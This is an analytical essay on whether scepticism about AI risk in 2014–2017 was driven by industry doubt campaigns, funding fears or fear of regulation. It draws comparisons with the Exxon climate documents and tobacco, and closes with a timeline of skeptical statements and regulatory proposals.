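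In 2015 journalists published internal Exxon documents on global warming, some from the 1970s. ExxonMobil (formed when Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999) replied that its critics were quoting selectively, and challenged people to read all the documents and make up their own minds. In response, Supran and Oreskes (2017) collected 187 documents for *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*: 32 internal files, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications, and 36 New York Times "advertorials" (paid advertisements in the style of opinion pieces).

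The two researchers coded each document by whether it acknowledged that global warming was real and caused by humans, doubted it, did both, or took no position. One coded every document, then both separately coded a random sample of 36 and agreed on the overall position 89% of the time.

Among the documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed publications and 80% of the internal files acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt. Each advertorial cost roughly $31,000 in 2016 prices and could reach millions of readers, while the typical peer-reviewed publication had about 21 citations. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company had misled the public about climate science, but they disagreed with critics who alleged that it had suppressed its research.

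The 80% figure depends on an allowance for reasonable doubt. Supran and Oreskes excused doubts about whether warming was real in documents up to 1990, and doubts about whether humans caused it in documents up to 1995, because the UN's climate panel first reached those conclusions in those years. Almost all the internal files are from before 1990, so the allowance makes a large difference. Without it, 17% of the internal files that took a position only acknowledged human-caused warming, 61% both acknowledged and doubted it, and 22% only doubted it.

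An internal Exxon briefing from 1982 is an example of the mixed documents. It estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would raise temperatures by about 1.3 to 3.1°C. It also said that there was no unambiguous evidence of warming yet, and that nobody was likely to detect any before 1995. Exxon's scientists therefore expected a harm that they could not yet measure. That is less damning than the 80% figure suggests, but it is still very different from a 1997 Mobil advertorial that claimed people still did not know what role man-made gases might play. By 1988–89, Exxon's public affairs strategy was to "emphasize the uncertainty".

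Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), then tested how accurate the company's forecasts had been. They found 16 temperature projections in 12 documents from 1977 to 2003, digitized the graphs, and compared them with the temperatures that followed. They classed a projection as accurate if its difference from the observed trend was within the statistical uncertainty. Between 63% and 83% were accurate, depending on how they counted and whether they corrected for carbon dioxide levels that differed from the forecast. On average, the projections implied warming of 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 academic and government projections from roughly the same period.

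They also calculated a "skill score", which is 100% for a perfect forecast and zero for one no better than assuming no warming. The company's models averaged 72% or 75%, depending on the method. Yet in 2015 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that the models were not good enough to predict how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon's 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3°C between the two levels.

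That comparison shows what the company knew, but Tillerson himself may never have read the 1982 briefing. In any large company, a scientist's alarm doesn't prove that an executive who reassures the public is insincere, unless the executive knew about it. Some of the alarm did reach senior management at Exxon, because scientists presented their projections to them.

An ExxonMobil vice president, Vijay Swarup, objected that the 2017 study covered less than 3% of the available advertorials and blurred the line between Exxon and Mobil. The second complaint had some merit, since most of the evidence of early knowledge came from Exxon, while the advertorials before the merger were Mobil's. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, answered that at most 4% of all the advertorials took a position on climate change, and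 that a new analysis of 1,448 advertisements strengthened their result. They also presented a 1983 report in which Mobil discussed possible flooding of coastal cities and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels.

These researchers have interests of their own. A Rockefeller family foundation helped pay for the 2017 study, and Supran and Oreskes have advised on lawsuits against oil companies. But readers who distrust them can check their counts against the same documents.

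### Five tests for a campaign

The two histories suggest five things to look for before saying that an industry manufactured doubt.

| Test | Tobacco | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| The company knew of the risk internally | Kessler found that the companies had known for fifty years or more | Exxon's scientists projected warming from 1977 |
| It said otherwise in public | Repeated denials that smoking caused disease | Doubt in 81% of the advertorials that took a position |
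| It paid for doubt | $1.2 million for the research committee's first year | About $31,000 for each advertorial |
| It coordinated the doubt with others | The Plaza Hotel meeting and Panzer's "single strategy" | The 1998 plan, with drafters from several companies and policy groups |
| It hid its role | A public relations firm ran the research committee | The plan for an "educational foundation" with staff on loan from industry |

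The first two tests concern honesty, and a company that met only those would be guilty of guarded speech. An organised campaign also requires payment and coordination. It doesn't have to hide its sponsor, and Mobil put its name on its advertorials, but hiding the sponsor makes the doubt more persuasive and the campaign harder to find.

Payment alone is weak evidence of manufactured doubt, since a company may sincerely think a risk is imaginary and pay people to say so. The tobacco and oil cases became so damaging because investigators could compare the spending with what the companies already knew about the risks.

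That comparison is much harder to make for AI risk, because the tobacco and oil companies eventually contradicted scientists' measurements of harm. By 1953 researchers had linked cigarettes to cancer in patients, and before the 1997 advertorials the UN's climate panel had detected a human influence on the climate. Superintelligence was still hypothetical in 2014–2017, so companies had no such measurements to contradict.

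Exxon in 1982 is a closer parallel, since its scientists were forecasting a harm that nobody had yet detected. But they had physical models that outside researchers could compare with their own. Applying Supran and Oreskes' allowance to AI would probably excuse nearly all the skepticism of 2014–2017, because no comparable scientific body had concluded that the danger was real.

An investigator can still apply the first two tests to AI by comparing executives' public statements with their private beliefs. A mismatch would count as evidence even if the risk later turned out to be imaginary. The tests for payment, coordination and hidden sponsorship need no change.

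### How much would silence prove?

If investigators find no such documents about AI risk in 2014–2017, part of the reason could be that incriminating files often take a long time to surface. The earliest Exxon projections, from 1977, became public 38 years later, in 2015. Yeaman's 1963 memo took about three decades. The "Doubt is our product" memo came out after ten years, according to Kenyon (2016), and the petroleum institute's plan leaked within months. As of October 2026, the AI dispute is nine to twelve years old, and Yeaman's memo and the Exxon projections were still secret after that long.

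A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the delay matters. Before looking at any documents, an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that companies ran an organised campaign of doubt about AI risk. She thinks a real campaign would have had a 50% chance of coming to light by now. In 100 such cases, 20 would involve a campaign, and 10 of those would have been exposed. Of the 90 cases with no exposed campaign, 10 would involve a hidden one. So if no campaign has come to light, she should lower her estimate from 20% to about 11%.

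If a real campaign had only a 10% chance of exposure, 2 of the 20 would have been exposed. Of the 98 situations with no exposure, 18 would still contain a campaign, so her estimate would fall only to about 18%. With a 90% chance of exposure, it would fall to about 2%. The lack of exposure doesn't raise the estimate in any of these cases, so she can't treat missing documents as a sign that someone hid them well.

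We can't tell from the tobacco and oil files which estimate of the chance of exposure is right, because the files contain only secrets that came out. The chance also depends on the size of the supposed campaign. A scheme like the tobacco industry's involves several companies, a public relations firm and many employees, any of whom might talk or be subpoenaed. A quiet understanding between one company and one policy group involves far fewer people, so the absence of documents is weaker evidence against it.

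## Did researchers dismiss AI risk to protect their funding?

Academic researchers could have tried to protect their grants by telling reporters that superintelligence was nonsense, without any help from a public relations firm or a hidden sponsor. The evidence for this version of the charge would therefore lie mostly in what researchers said about money, in print or to one another. Between 2014 and 2017, several prominent academics worried openly about the field's image. Fewer linked that worry to funding, and no named researcher is known to have admitted that funding influenced their statements about AI risk.

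### Why alarm could look expensive

Older researchers had reason to dislike both hype and alarm, because the AI winters had followed claims the field couldn't live up to. At the 1984 debate that gave the winters their name, the organiser described a worst case in which companies lost interest, grants dried up and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He thought this unlikely, but he wanted the field to guard against it by disciplining itself and educating the public. AI researchers were therefore discussing how to manage public expectations to protect their funding thirty years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

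Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who also headed Facebook's AI laboratory, made the same point in February 2015. He told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that describing modern AI as working like the brain was dangerous because it led to hype, and that AI had gone through several winters because people had claimed things they couldn't deliver. He was complaining about sales talk, but warnings about superintelligence can raise the same expectations.

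The sudden publicity of 2015 forced the field's leaders to discuss what to say in public. IJCAI, one of the largest AI conferences, held a panel on the question on 29 July, according to its programme note *Who speaks for AI?* (2015). In *Don't think of a Killer Robot* (2015), Subbarao Kambhampati, who took part in the panel, complained that much of the public debate was about "stopping evil AI". He wanted researchers to emphasise the benefits of AI rather than "dwell merely on the possible safety and security issues". He was also in charge of the next year's conference programme. He explained that he and his colleagues had deliberately chosen the theme "Human-Aware AI", although a theme about stopping the risks of AI would have better suited the mood of the press.

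Kambhampati was about to become president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's largest professional society, so his advice carried weight. His statement comes closest to guarded speech of any public statement by an academic in these years, because he was telling colleagues what to stress for the sake of the field's image.

But he never mentioned funding, and his example of unhelpful coverage was about autonomous weapons, not superintelligence. He also said professional societies should help legislators and the public hear all sides of an issue. Two years later, as AAAI's president, he was among the experts who called Musk's message overly alarmist, according to Fulton Schools' *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk*, a news digest from his university. Nothing suggests he privately disagreed.

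In December 2015 a newsletter for AI researchers published *Who Speaks for AI?* (Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), which collected ten short answers from leading academics to the panel's question. Peter Stone of the University of Texas wanted a spokesperson or committee to respond quickly to misstatements that were "potentially damaging to the field". Charles Isbell and Michael Littman regretted that no scientific voice offered "a clear riposte" when Hollywood frightened people with Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. They suggested that the field work through the Computing Research Association, an American body whose mission includes helping to "make the case for federal investment in research".

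Isbell and Littman thus wanted a single organisation to calm fears about AI and to ask the government for money. Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, said AAAI was doing similar work. Its officers answered questions from the press, and he and a former president had published an article that tried to put fears about AI's long-term future into perspective. AAAI had also just set up a committee for "encouraging government funding of AI research".

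These arrangements are good evidence of a conflict of interest, which is the weakest form of the charge. An organisation that asks for grants would rather the public didn't think its members' work may end the world. But professional societies in most sciences both educate the public and ask for money, and doing both doesn't make the education dishonest. AAAI had also formed a second committee on the ethical use of AI at the same time.

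In the ten answers, no one argues that talk of AI risk would cost the field money or mentions another AI winter. Researchers might well have kept such a thought to themselves, so its absence is only mild evidence against the charge. Funding wasn't a forbidden subject, though. Stuart Russell, the best-known advocate in the group, listed adequate research funding among the legitimate purposes for which a scientific society may take a position, along with the field's reputation, which he thought harmful uses of AI could damage. Concern for that reputation could lead a researcher to play risks down or, as with Russell, to insist on discussing them.

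### The paper on malevolent AI

The only known report of researchers privately raising concerns about funding with AI risk advocates is a single sentence in Yampolskiy's 2021 survey of AI risk skepticism. He wrote that "some senior researchers" were concerned about a paper's effect on the future development and funding of AI research, and had contacted its authors. His reference list identifies the paper as *Unethical Research: How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence*, which he and Federico Pistono wrote for an ethics workshop in 2016. Yampolskiy was therefore one of the two people contacted, although he refers to the authors in the third person.

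Yampolskiy doesn't name, count or quote the researchers. He also doesn't date their messages, so some may have arrived after 2017. Readers have only his summary, written up to five years later in a paper arguing that skeptics have a conflict of interest. The story is still plausible, because senior academics do write to colleagues about papers they dislike, and he would have had little reason to invent such a modest claim.

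If the summary is accurate, at least a few senior people believed that a paper about dangerous AI could hurt the field's funding. That is direct evidence of a conflict of interest, and it is better evidence than the history of AI winters, which only lets outsiders guess what researchers feared. It may also be evidence that other people were under pressure to be guarded, though Yampolskiy doesn't report that anyone asked the authors to withdraw or soften the paper.

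We can't tell from the story what the senior researchers thought about AI risk. Yampolskiy took their reaction as a sign of how strong the paper's argument was. On his reading, they may have found it convincing, in which case any public dismissal of the risk would not have reflected what they believed. But they may just have thought it irresponsible to publish a paper whose title presented it as instructions for building a malevolent AI. A researcher who worried about AI risk could also object to that title, and could add that it would look terrible to funders.

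Yampolskiy also catalogued skeptics' objections. One, which he called "Keep it Quiet", is that public discussion of AI risk may endanger research funding, invite regulation and bring on another AI winter. He didn't attribute the argument to anyone, and his only citation in that entry is to Seth Baum, for a more general concern about the field's reputation. Another objection, in a list he planned to analyse later, comes from people afraid that important AI researchers would be angry with them and retaliate. That is a fairly precise description of guarded speech, but Yampolskiy again gave no name or case. Unattributed entries can't show that anyone used these arguments between 2014 and 2017 or was influenced by them.

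### Complaints about hype that weren't about money

Researchers who complained about hype usually gave a scientific reason. In early 2015 Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* reported how several researchers reacted to warnings from Gates and Musk. They generally did not expect superintelligence soon, because they struggled daily to make AI systems work at all. One of them was Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind most of the decade's progress in AI. He spoke about the present state of AI and left open what might happen in the distant future.

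Bengio returned to the subject a year later in an interview with MIT Technology Review, which reported that many people developing AI found the direst warnings "overblown". V_V, in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted his remark that some people were "grossly overestimating the progress that has been made". He explained that the results that impressed them came from many years of small steps. A researcher could make this point to protect the field from another disappointment, but also because it was true. Bengio didn't mention funding, and other specialists could check his claim against the published results.

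Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the July 2015 panel, cited the public funding of his research as the reason he owed the public an informed opinion. In his answer for Eaton and colleagues, he wrote that he was "deeply concerned" by famous people's warnings because those who knew what current AI could do had taken no part in the debate. He did not believe that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. His statement is evidence of a conflict of interest at most, and he disclosed it himself.

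Researchers could also dislike hype without dismissing the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015) republished an essay that found surprisingly little disagreement between skeptics and believers. Both groups wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, and neither wanted panic or a ban on AI research. The essay concluded that AI researchers agree that "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". The institute was looking for allies, and may have chosen a text that made agreement look easy. But the description fits researchers such as LeCun, who had signed the institute's open letter and still complained about exaggeration.

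Barbara Grosz of Harvard asked researchers not to exaggerate AI's benefits or its risks. She also thought the press was neglecting both the concerns that many in the field had about AI's effects on society and the serious work on reducing its risks. Her contribution would have broken any unspoken rule among leading academics that talk of danger was bad for business.

### How much money was at stake?

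Funding for AI research was growing in these years. The White House reported in October 2016 that the federal government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015, and estimated $1.2 billion for 2016. Companies spent far more. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that the large technology companies put $20 billion to $30 billion into AI in 2016, a sum that included deploying products and buying other companies as well as research. The range is wide partly because there was no agreed definition of AI.

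New money for AI safety was small beside these totals. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review by an American charity evaluator, put the annual budgets of the two best-known institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, at about $1 million each. Musk's $10 million, which the Future of Life Institute was to pass on to researchers, equalled about five years of their combined spending. The Leverhulme Foundation added $15 million, by Russell and Tegmark's figure, for a centre at Cambridge to study the future of intelligence. The two gifts totalled $25 million, about 2% of what the federal government spent on AI in 2015 alone.

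The largest sum is also the hardest to classify. In December 2015 Musk and other donors pledged $1 billion to OpenAI. Russell and Tegmark counted the pledge as an investment in beneficial AI and called it "arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history". But OpenAI said at the time that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. It also planned to build advanced AI, so most of its work would have counted as ordinary AI research anywhere else.

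The OpenAI pledge is evidence against the idea that alarm about AI would drive money away. Musk had warned about AI more loudly than almost anyone, and his worry led him to help fund more AI research. His $10 million also went to researchers who would otherwise have needed grants from elsewhere. None of the three sums came from an existing AI budget, so skeptics weren't losing grants to safety researchers.

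These figures show that alarm about AI risk had not caused an AI winter by the end of 2015, but they don't fully support Russell and Tegmark's view that fears for AI funding were unfounded. Funding was growing rapidly because speech and image recognition had started to work well, and it might have grown slightly faster without the warnings.

Baum argued that a booming field had little need to defend its funding, though people who remembered earlier busts may have felt otherwise. That argument depends on the boom lasting. Baum thought the boom rested largely on real accomplishments, but that the financial motive to dismiss AI risk could return if the boom ended.

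The argument is sensible, but researchers can still worry about losing funding during a boom, because busts follow booms. They coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, when companies were investing eagerly, and people who have recently gained a lot of money may be more nervous about losing it. The boom was also uneven. According to federal figures, public spending grew by less than a tenth between 2015 and 2016, so a university laboratory that relied on government grants would have benefited much less than Facebook did.

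Comparing veterans with newcomers gives a rough check on Baum's exception. If memories of past winters made researchers dismissive, veterans should have been more skeptical. Wooldridge fits, since he had worked in AI for more than 25 years. Russell doesn't, because he finished his doctorate in 1986, lived through the second winter and became the field's most prominent advocate for taking AI risk seriously. Andrew Ng doesn't either, because he finished his doctorate in the early 2000s, after both winters, and became one of the best-known skeptics. Three famous people prove very little, but these three don't support the idea that living through a winter decided who became a skeptic.

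Musk's gift also gave computer scientists a financial incentive to take AI risk seriously, since doing so could now win them a grant. Yampolskiy conceded in 2021 that, as an AI safety researcher, he would benefit if his field flourished. Conn wrote that few AI researchers worried about safety at the start of 2015 and that this changed quickly over the year. The new grants may have contributed, but that year also brought the Puerto Rico conference, two open letters and growing readership for Bostrom's book, so the timing doesn't show what effect the money had. Explanations that attribute skepticism to a grant need the same caution.

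### Fear of the cost and denial of the risk

Suppose Anna Lind, the invented speech researcher, tells a colleague that one more newspaper story about killer robots will keep her grant from being renewed. She is predicting what the grant committee will do. Her prediction, right or wrong, has no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous, and it doesn't show whether she thinks it is.

If Lind believes the danger is imaginary, she has good reason to resent a false alarm that costs her money. Her skepticism would then explain her complaint about money, and the charge would reverse cause and effect. If she privately believes the danger is real but tells reporters it isn't, her remark to the colleague helps show that she guards what she says in public. A third possibility is that years of worrying about grants have biased her belief.

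The public statements from 2014 to 2017 are mostly about consequences, usually damage to the field's reputation. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, openly warned of lost funding, but he was not an AI researcher. Such a prediction shows at most that the speaker saw an interest at stake. Showing a motive would require evidence that the speaker's opinion about the risk depended on that interest.

In 2009, five years before Bostrom's book and Musk's first warnings, AAAI convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel, whose report Yampolskiy quotes, was skeptical that machines would improve themselves in an "intelligence explosion" and equally skeptical about a large-scale loss of control. Researchers therefore did not invent these opinions in 2014 to protect their grants from the new alarm.

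The 2009 report doesn't entirely rule out that researchers were protecting their funding. The panel was already responding to public concern about AI, and it suggested outreach to tell people how unlikely the "radical outcomes" were. Some of its members would have remembered the last AI winter, and fear for the field's funding could have shaped their opinions long before 2014. But nobody has produced evidence that it did, and the panel's skepticism would look the same if its members had judged from experience that progress in AI was slow.

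The messages to Pistono and Yampolskiy could be more informative than any of these public documents. If a senior researcher wrote that their paper was right but should stay unpublished to protect funding, that would be the first documented case of what academics are accused of. A researcher who wrote that the paper was wrong and would also reduce the field's funding would be an ordinary skeptic with a practical complaint.

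## Did fear of regulation lead people to dismiss AI risk?

Fear of regulation could have led skeptics to dismiss AI risk only if they expected some regulation. From 2014 to 2017 no government appears to have proposed any limit on research into superintelligence, and most people raising concerns about AI risk were asking for more research. Several skeptics nevertheless warned that alarm about AI would lead to bad laws. These warnings are the best evidence that fear of regulation drove their skepticism, but they are hard to interpret, because someone who doubted the risk for other reasons might also have opposed regulation.

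### What regulation could anyone have feared?

American lawmakers had hardly begun to discuss AI. Calo (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, found no congressional hearings on it before 2016. The White House made the first serious attempt at a national policy. It asked the public for comments in June 2016 and received 161 responses, which informed the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published that October.

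The commenters generally agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice was inadvisable for the time being. They wanted agencies to adapt the rules that already covered products such as cars. The council similarly advised regulators to first check whether existing rules dealt with a new risk, and to look for ways to lower the cost if new rules threatened to slow useful inventions.

Its main examples were self-driving cars and drones, which the government did regulate. The highway safety agency could recall dangerous vehicles, and the aviation agency had introduced a rule for small drones that August. Manufacturers might well have worried about such rules, but calling superintelligence a fantasy would hardly have helped them, because the rules were about crashes.

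The council also discussed superintelligence and concluded that long-term concerns about it "should have little impact on current policy," because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not those concerns were justified. In the council's view, that meant addressing the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI and funding research on longer-term ones. Someone who accepted this reasoning could take AI risk seriously without supporting any new restrictions.

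The council did, however, adopt what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that AI with the full range of human abilities was at least decades away. If some interest had biased those experts, the bias could have affected government policy even though nobody was proposing a law.

European politicians went further. In January 2017 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee called for EU-wide rules on robots, and on 16 February the full Parliament adopted a resolution. The resolution was not binding, since the Parliament can ask the European Commission to propose a law but can't propose one itself. Members were mostly concerned with who should pay when a robot causes harm. They also wanted a register of advanced robots, a European agency for robotics and AI, and a voluntary code of conduct for engineers. They mentioned that AI might eventually surpass human intellectual capacity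 but did not ask for limits on research that might lead to this.

In September 2017, the US House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act. It would have mostly loosened the rules, letting manufacturers put many more self-driving cars on the road without meeting every existing safety standard. In December, members of both houses introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have set up an advisory committee. Neither bill became law, and neither would have restricted superintelligence research.

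Advocates mostly weren't asking for restrictions either. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015 called for research. A second letter that July called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which could have affected military robotics but not general AI research. Elon Musk was a partial exception. In the October 2014 MIT talk where he compared AI to "summoning the demon", he said he was increasingly inclined to think that AI needed some national or international oversight, though he didn't say what the overseers should do.

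A researcher who feared rules on superintelligence before the summer of 2017 was therefore afraid of something that nobody had drafted.

### Warnings about bad policy

Some people did expect such rules. In September 2016 a panel of 17 experts published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100). Stuart Russell later blamed tribalism for the panel's doubt that superhuman robots were even possible. The panel included Oren Etzioni, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington.

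The AI100 panel considered it misguided to regulate AI in general, because AI has no clear definition and its risks vary greatly by use. The panel also thought pressure for more and tougher regulation was probably inevitable. It warned that scaremongering could turn people against technologies that would benefit everyone, and that rules which stifled innovation or drove it abroad would be counterproductive.

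This is strong evidence that prominent skeptics already linked alarm to regulation, and disliked where it might lead, ten months before Musk asked the governors for a regulator. But the panel also wanted government at every level to acquire expertise in AI, and it wanted to remove obstacles to research on fairness, security and privacy. Those recommendations would be surprising from a group that simply wanted the government to stay away.

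The panel's warning also follows from its view of the risk. If superintelligence is impossible or very distant, rules against it have drawbacks and protect nobody. The panel would probably have written the same warning whether it held this view sincerely or because it disliked regulation. Its claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible looks weaker because, as Russell complained, it gave no argument for it.

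Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who taught at Stanford, gave a similar warning in *AI's PR Problem*, published in MIT Technology Review in March 2017. He blamed public fear partly on the name "artificial intelligence" and on the habit of describing programs as if they had minds. He worried that these misunderstandings would lead to counterproductive public policy. The think tank ITIF was giving policymakers similar warnings.

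Advocates knew about these worries. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017) described AI researchers who feared that regulation would be misguided at best, and at worst would stifle innovation and help companies overseas. They did not accuse these researchers of denying the risk for that reason.

### Musk's speech to the governors

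On 15 July 2017, Musk spoke to more than thirty governors at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island, where Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada questioned him. According to Inverse, Musk quieted the room when he called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization."

Musk told the governors that he had seen the most advanced AI and that people should be really concerned about it. He said he kept sounding the alarm, but people would not know how to react until they saw robots "going down the street killing people". He thought AI was a rare case in which governments should regulate before anything went wrong, because by the time they reacted it would be too late.

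It is less clear how strict he wanted the rules to be. *Elon Musk Is Wrong about Artificial Intelligence and the Precautionary Principle*, a reply in the libertarian magazine Reason, quoted him as saying that regulators should tell developers to "make sure this is safe and then you can go—otherwise, slow down." That would restrain research if regulators applied it to laboratories. But Aguirre and colleagues pointed to another part of the speech, in which Musk said that a new agency should first learn what AI developers were doing, and write rules to protect the public only once it understood the situation.

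Journalists and commentators disagreed about whether Musk's call for a regulator was new. Hagemann (2017), in *Have We Reached Peak AI Hysteria?*, written for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought it was apparently the first time Musk had asked for such strict rules in advance. The Register's *AI bots will kill us all!* (2017) described him as demanding government intervention "again". Musk had indeed raised the idea of oversight in 2014, but asking governors for a regulator was a much more definite step.

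Musk's position soon appeared milder. On 4 August, Korosec (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* that he had added some pragmatism to his warnings. The Future of Life Institute's writers, who were milder than Musk, wanted officials to learn about AI and AI safety research, and thought it too early to focus on whether regulation would be good or bad.

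Brooks replied two days after Musk's speech, telling an audience at MIT, "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas." Brooks had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded two robot companies. According to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, he argued that people who gave such warnings did not work in AI, while those who did knew how hard it was to get anything to work as a product. Brooks was right about Musk and Stephen Hawking, but Russell had worked in AI for decades.

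Two executives agreed with Brooks on the same occasion. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, objected to stoking fears about a dystopian future. Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics said, "We will always be in charge of our technology." Their business interest in robots gave all three a conflict of interest. But Axios quoted none of them saying that regulation would hurt their companies, and Brooks himself suggested a topic for regulation, though perhaps mostly to embarrass Musk.

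Calo made nearly the same jibe. Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems* quoted him saying it was ironic for Musk to warn that AI might kill everyone when a person had already died in a self-driving Tesla.

Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of AAAI, was also a trustee of the Partnership on AI, whose members included the leading AI companies. In an interview with Inverse, he called Musk's scenarios "far-fetched" and complained that Musk's "megaphone" was distorting public debate. He accepted that a small number of people might think about superintelligence, and he wanted an open discussion of AI's effects on society.

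He also pointed to the White House report as a better guide, and said it left out superintelligence because the worry wasn't valid. He was wrong, since the National Science and Technology Council had discussed superintelligence and advised "some attention" to the possibility. Still, if he wanted to keep the government out of AI, it was odd to recommend a document about how the government should regulate AI products.

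*Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) collected replies that went further into policy. Etzioni called Musk's concern a distraction from the effects of AI on jobs and weapons. He wanted to educate the public "instead of creating a new regulatory body", and suggested research on AI systems that would monitor other AI systems. He concluded that "AI needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming." Of all the replies, his comes closest to fitting the charge, because he dismissed the danger and attacked regulation in the same few sentences.

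Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, also called Musk alarmist. He thought machines as smart as humans were probably at least 50 years away and that researchers would have safeguards ready by then. Yet he wanted governments to start regulating AI immediately, because of biased algorithms, autonomous weapons, threats to privacy and the distortion of political debate. He said technology companies had begun regulating themselves to avoid government rules, and he doubted they should be left to do so.

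Martin Ford, who had written a book about automation and jobs, called Musk's concerns about existential risk "legitimate" but considered the danger at least 30 to 50 years away. He opposed immediate restrictions on AI because the United States was competing with China.

Walsh's and Ford's answers show that a person's opinion of the risk didn't determine his opinion of regulation. They also weaken the inference from Etzioni's answer that fear of regulation led him to dismiss the risk. Someone who dismisses a danger and opposes a rule in the same answer may have a separate reason for each, and some people held only the first opinion while others held only the second.

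### Skeptics who wanted more policy

About six weeks after his remark about the Pacific, Etzioni proposed rules himself in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New York Times on 1 September 2017. He still called Musk's view alarmist, and he opposed slowing down AI research because he thought China would then overtake the United States. But he wanted AI systems to obey every law that applied to their human operators, to disclose that they weren't human, and to get permission before keeping or passing on confidential information.

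Etzioni also said that any AI must have an "off switch" that nothing could defeat. Advocates had been worrying about this very problem.

Etzioni's rule on confidential information could have inconvenienced companies that collect data through voice assistants and similar products, so general hostility to regulation does not easily explain his skepticism. He could still have had a narrower fear of regulation, because none of his proposals would have restricted research, and people sometimes support mild rules to head off strict ones. No known evidence suggests that he was doing this. His objection in July to a regulator for AI as a whole is compatible with the rules he proposed in September for particular uses.

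Calo is a clearer counterexample. He thought it might be unwise or impossible to pass general laws on AI so early, but he wanted governments to build expertise, investigate AI's effects and change existing law where necessary. He listed biased decisions, weapons, safety certification, privacy and lost jobs as subjects that needed attention.

Calo was also suspicious of industry, and predicted that the few companies dominating AI would prefer ethical standards to binding rules because they could ignore the standards without being punished. He disclosed that the laboratory he helped direct received money from Microsoft, among others. Whether or not that money influenced him, he warned readers about a preference that Microsoft probably shared.

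Calo nonetheless found the usual story about superintelligence implausible because it requires a machine primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, but advanced enough to outwit all of humanity. Advocates would answer that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable system could pursue a trivial goal. This disagreement is about how minds work, and someone could take either side without having an opinion on regulation.

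Calo's other argument, which he considered the best reason not to focus on superintelligence, was that doing so used up attention needed for urgent problems. He thought a shortage of policymaking might follow, which he called an "AI Policy Winter," a phrase he borrowed from the information scientist Solon Barocas. So he was afraid that alarm about superintelligence would lead to too little regulation.

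Skepticism can therefore serve people who want more regulation as well as those who want less. A campaigner who wants Congress to deal with biased algorithms this year may see concern about superintelligence as competing for its attention, and may judge the arguments for that concern too harshly. There is as much reason to suspect this motive in Calo as to suspect Brooks of being swayed by a dislike of regulation. But there is no evidence that it affected Calo's judgment, and he conceded that even a remote chance of catastrophe might deserve some attention.

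Calo also described the people worried about AI less carefully than he treated their arguments. The Irish Times (2017) quoted him as writing that claims of an AI apocalypse came almost exclusively from people such as Musk, Hawking and Nick Bostrom, who had no formal training in the field. In the essay, Calo says he has no formal training in AI either and acknowledges that Russell and other established computer scientists shared some of the concern.

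Like Etzioni, Brooks objected to rules aimed at a technique and was more open to rules about its use. In a later blog post about autonomous weapons, he argued that banning AI in weapons would be futile because engineers could build similar weapons with other technology. He advised people who disliked what the weapons did to work for a ban on that behaviour.

Musk also pursued a rule on autonomous weapons. In August 2017, he and 115 other entrepreneurs wrote to the United Nations about them. Simonite (2017) pointed out in *Sorry, Banning 'Killer Robots' Just Isn't Practical* that, despite the headlines, the letter did not explicitly call for a ban. Musk, the most prominent advocate of regulation, was thus putting some of his effort into a problem that many skeptics also took seriously.

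### Which came first?

A rule could have led someone to dismiss AI risk only if they had already heard of the rule or expected it. The table below lists the main skeptical statements beside the proposals and calls for rules.

| Date | Skeptical statements | Proposals and calls for rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Panel of AI researchers doubts an "intelligence explosion" | None on superintelligence |
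| October 2014 | | Musk suggests some oversight |
| November 2014 | Brooks publishes a post against fear of malevolent AI | |
| December 2015 | Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun call human-level AI very distant | |
| September 2016 | AI100 report; Etzioni's article against Bostrom | |
| October 2016 | White House report gives superintelligence "little impact" on policy | Same report favours adapting existing rules |
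| February 2017 | | European Parliament asks for rules on robots |
| July 2017 | Brooks, Kambhampati and Etzioni reply to Musk | Musk asks US governors for a regulator |

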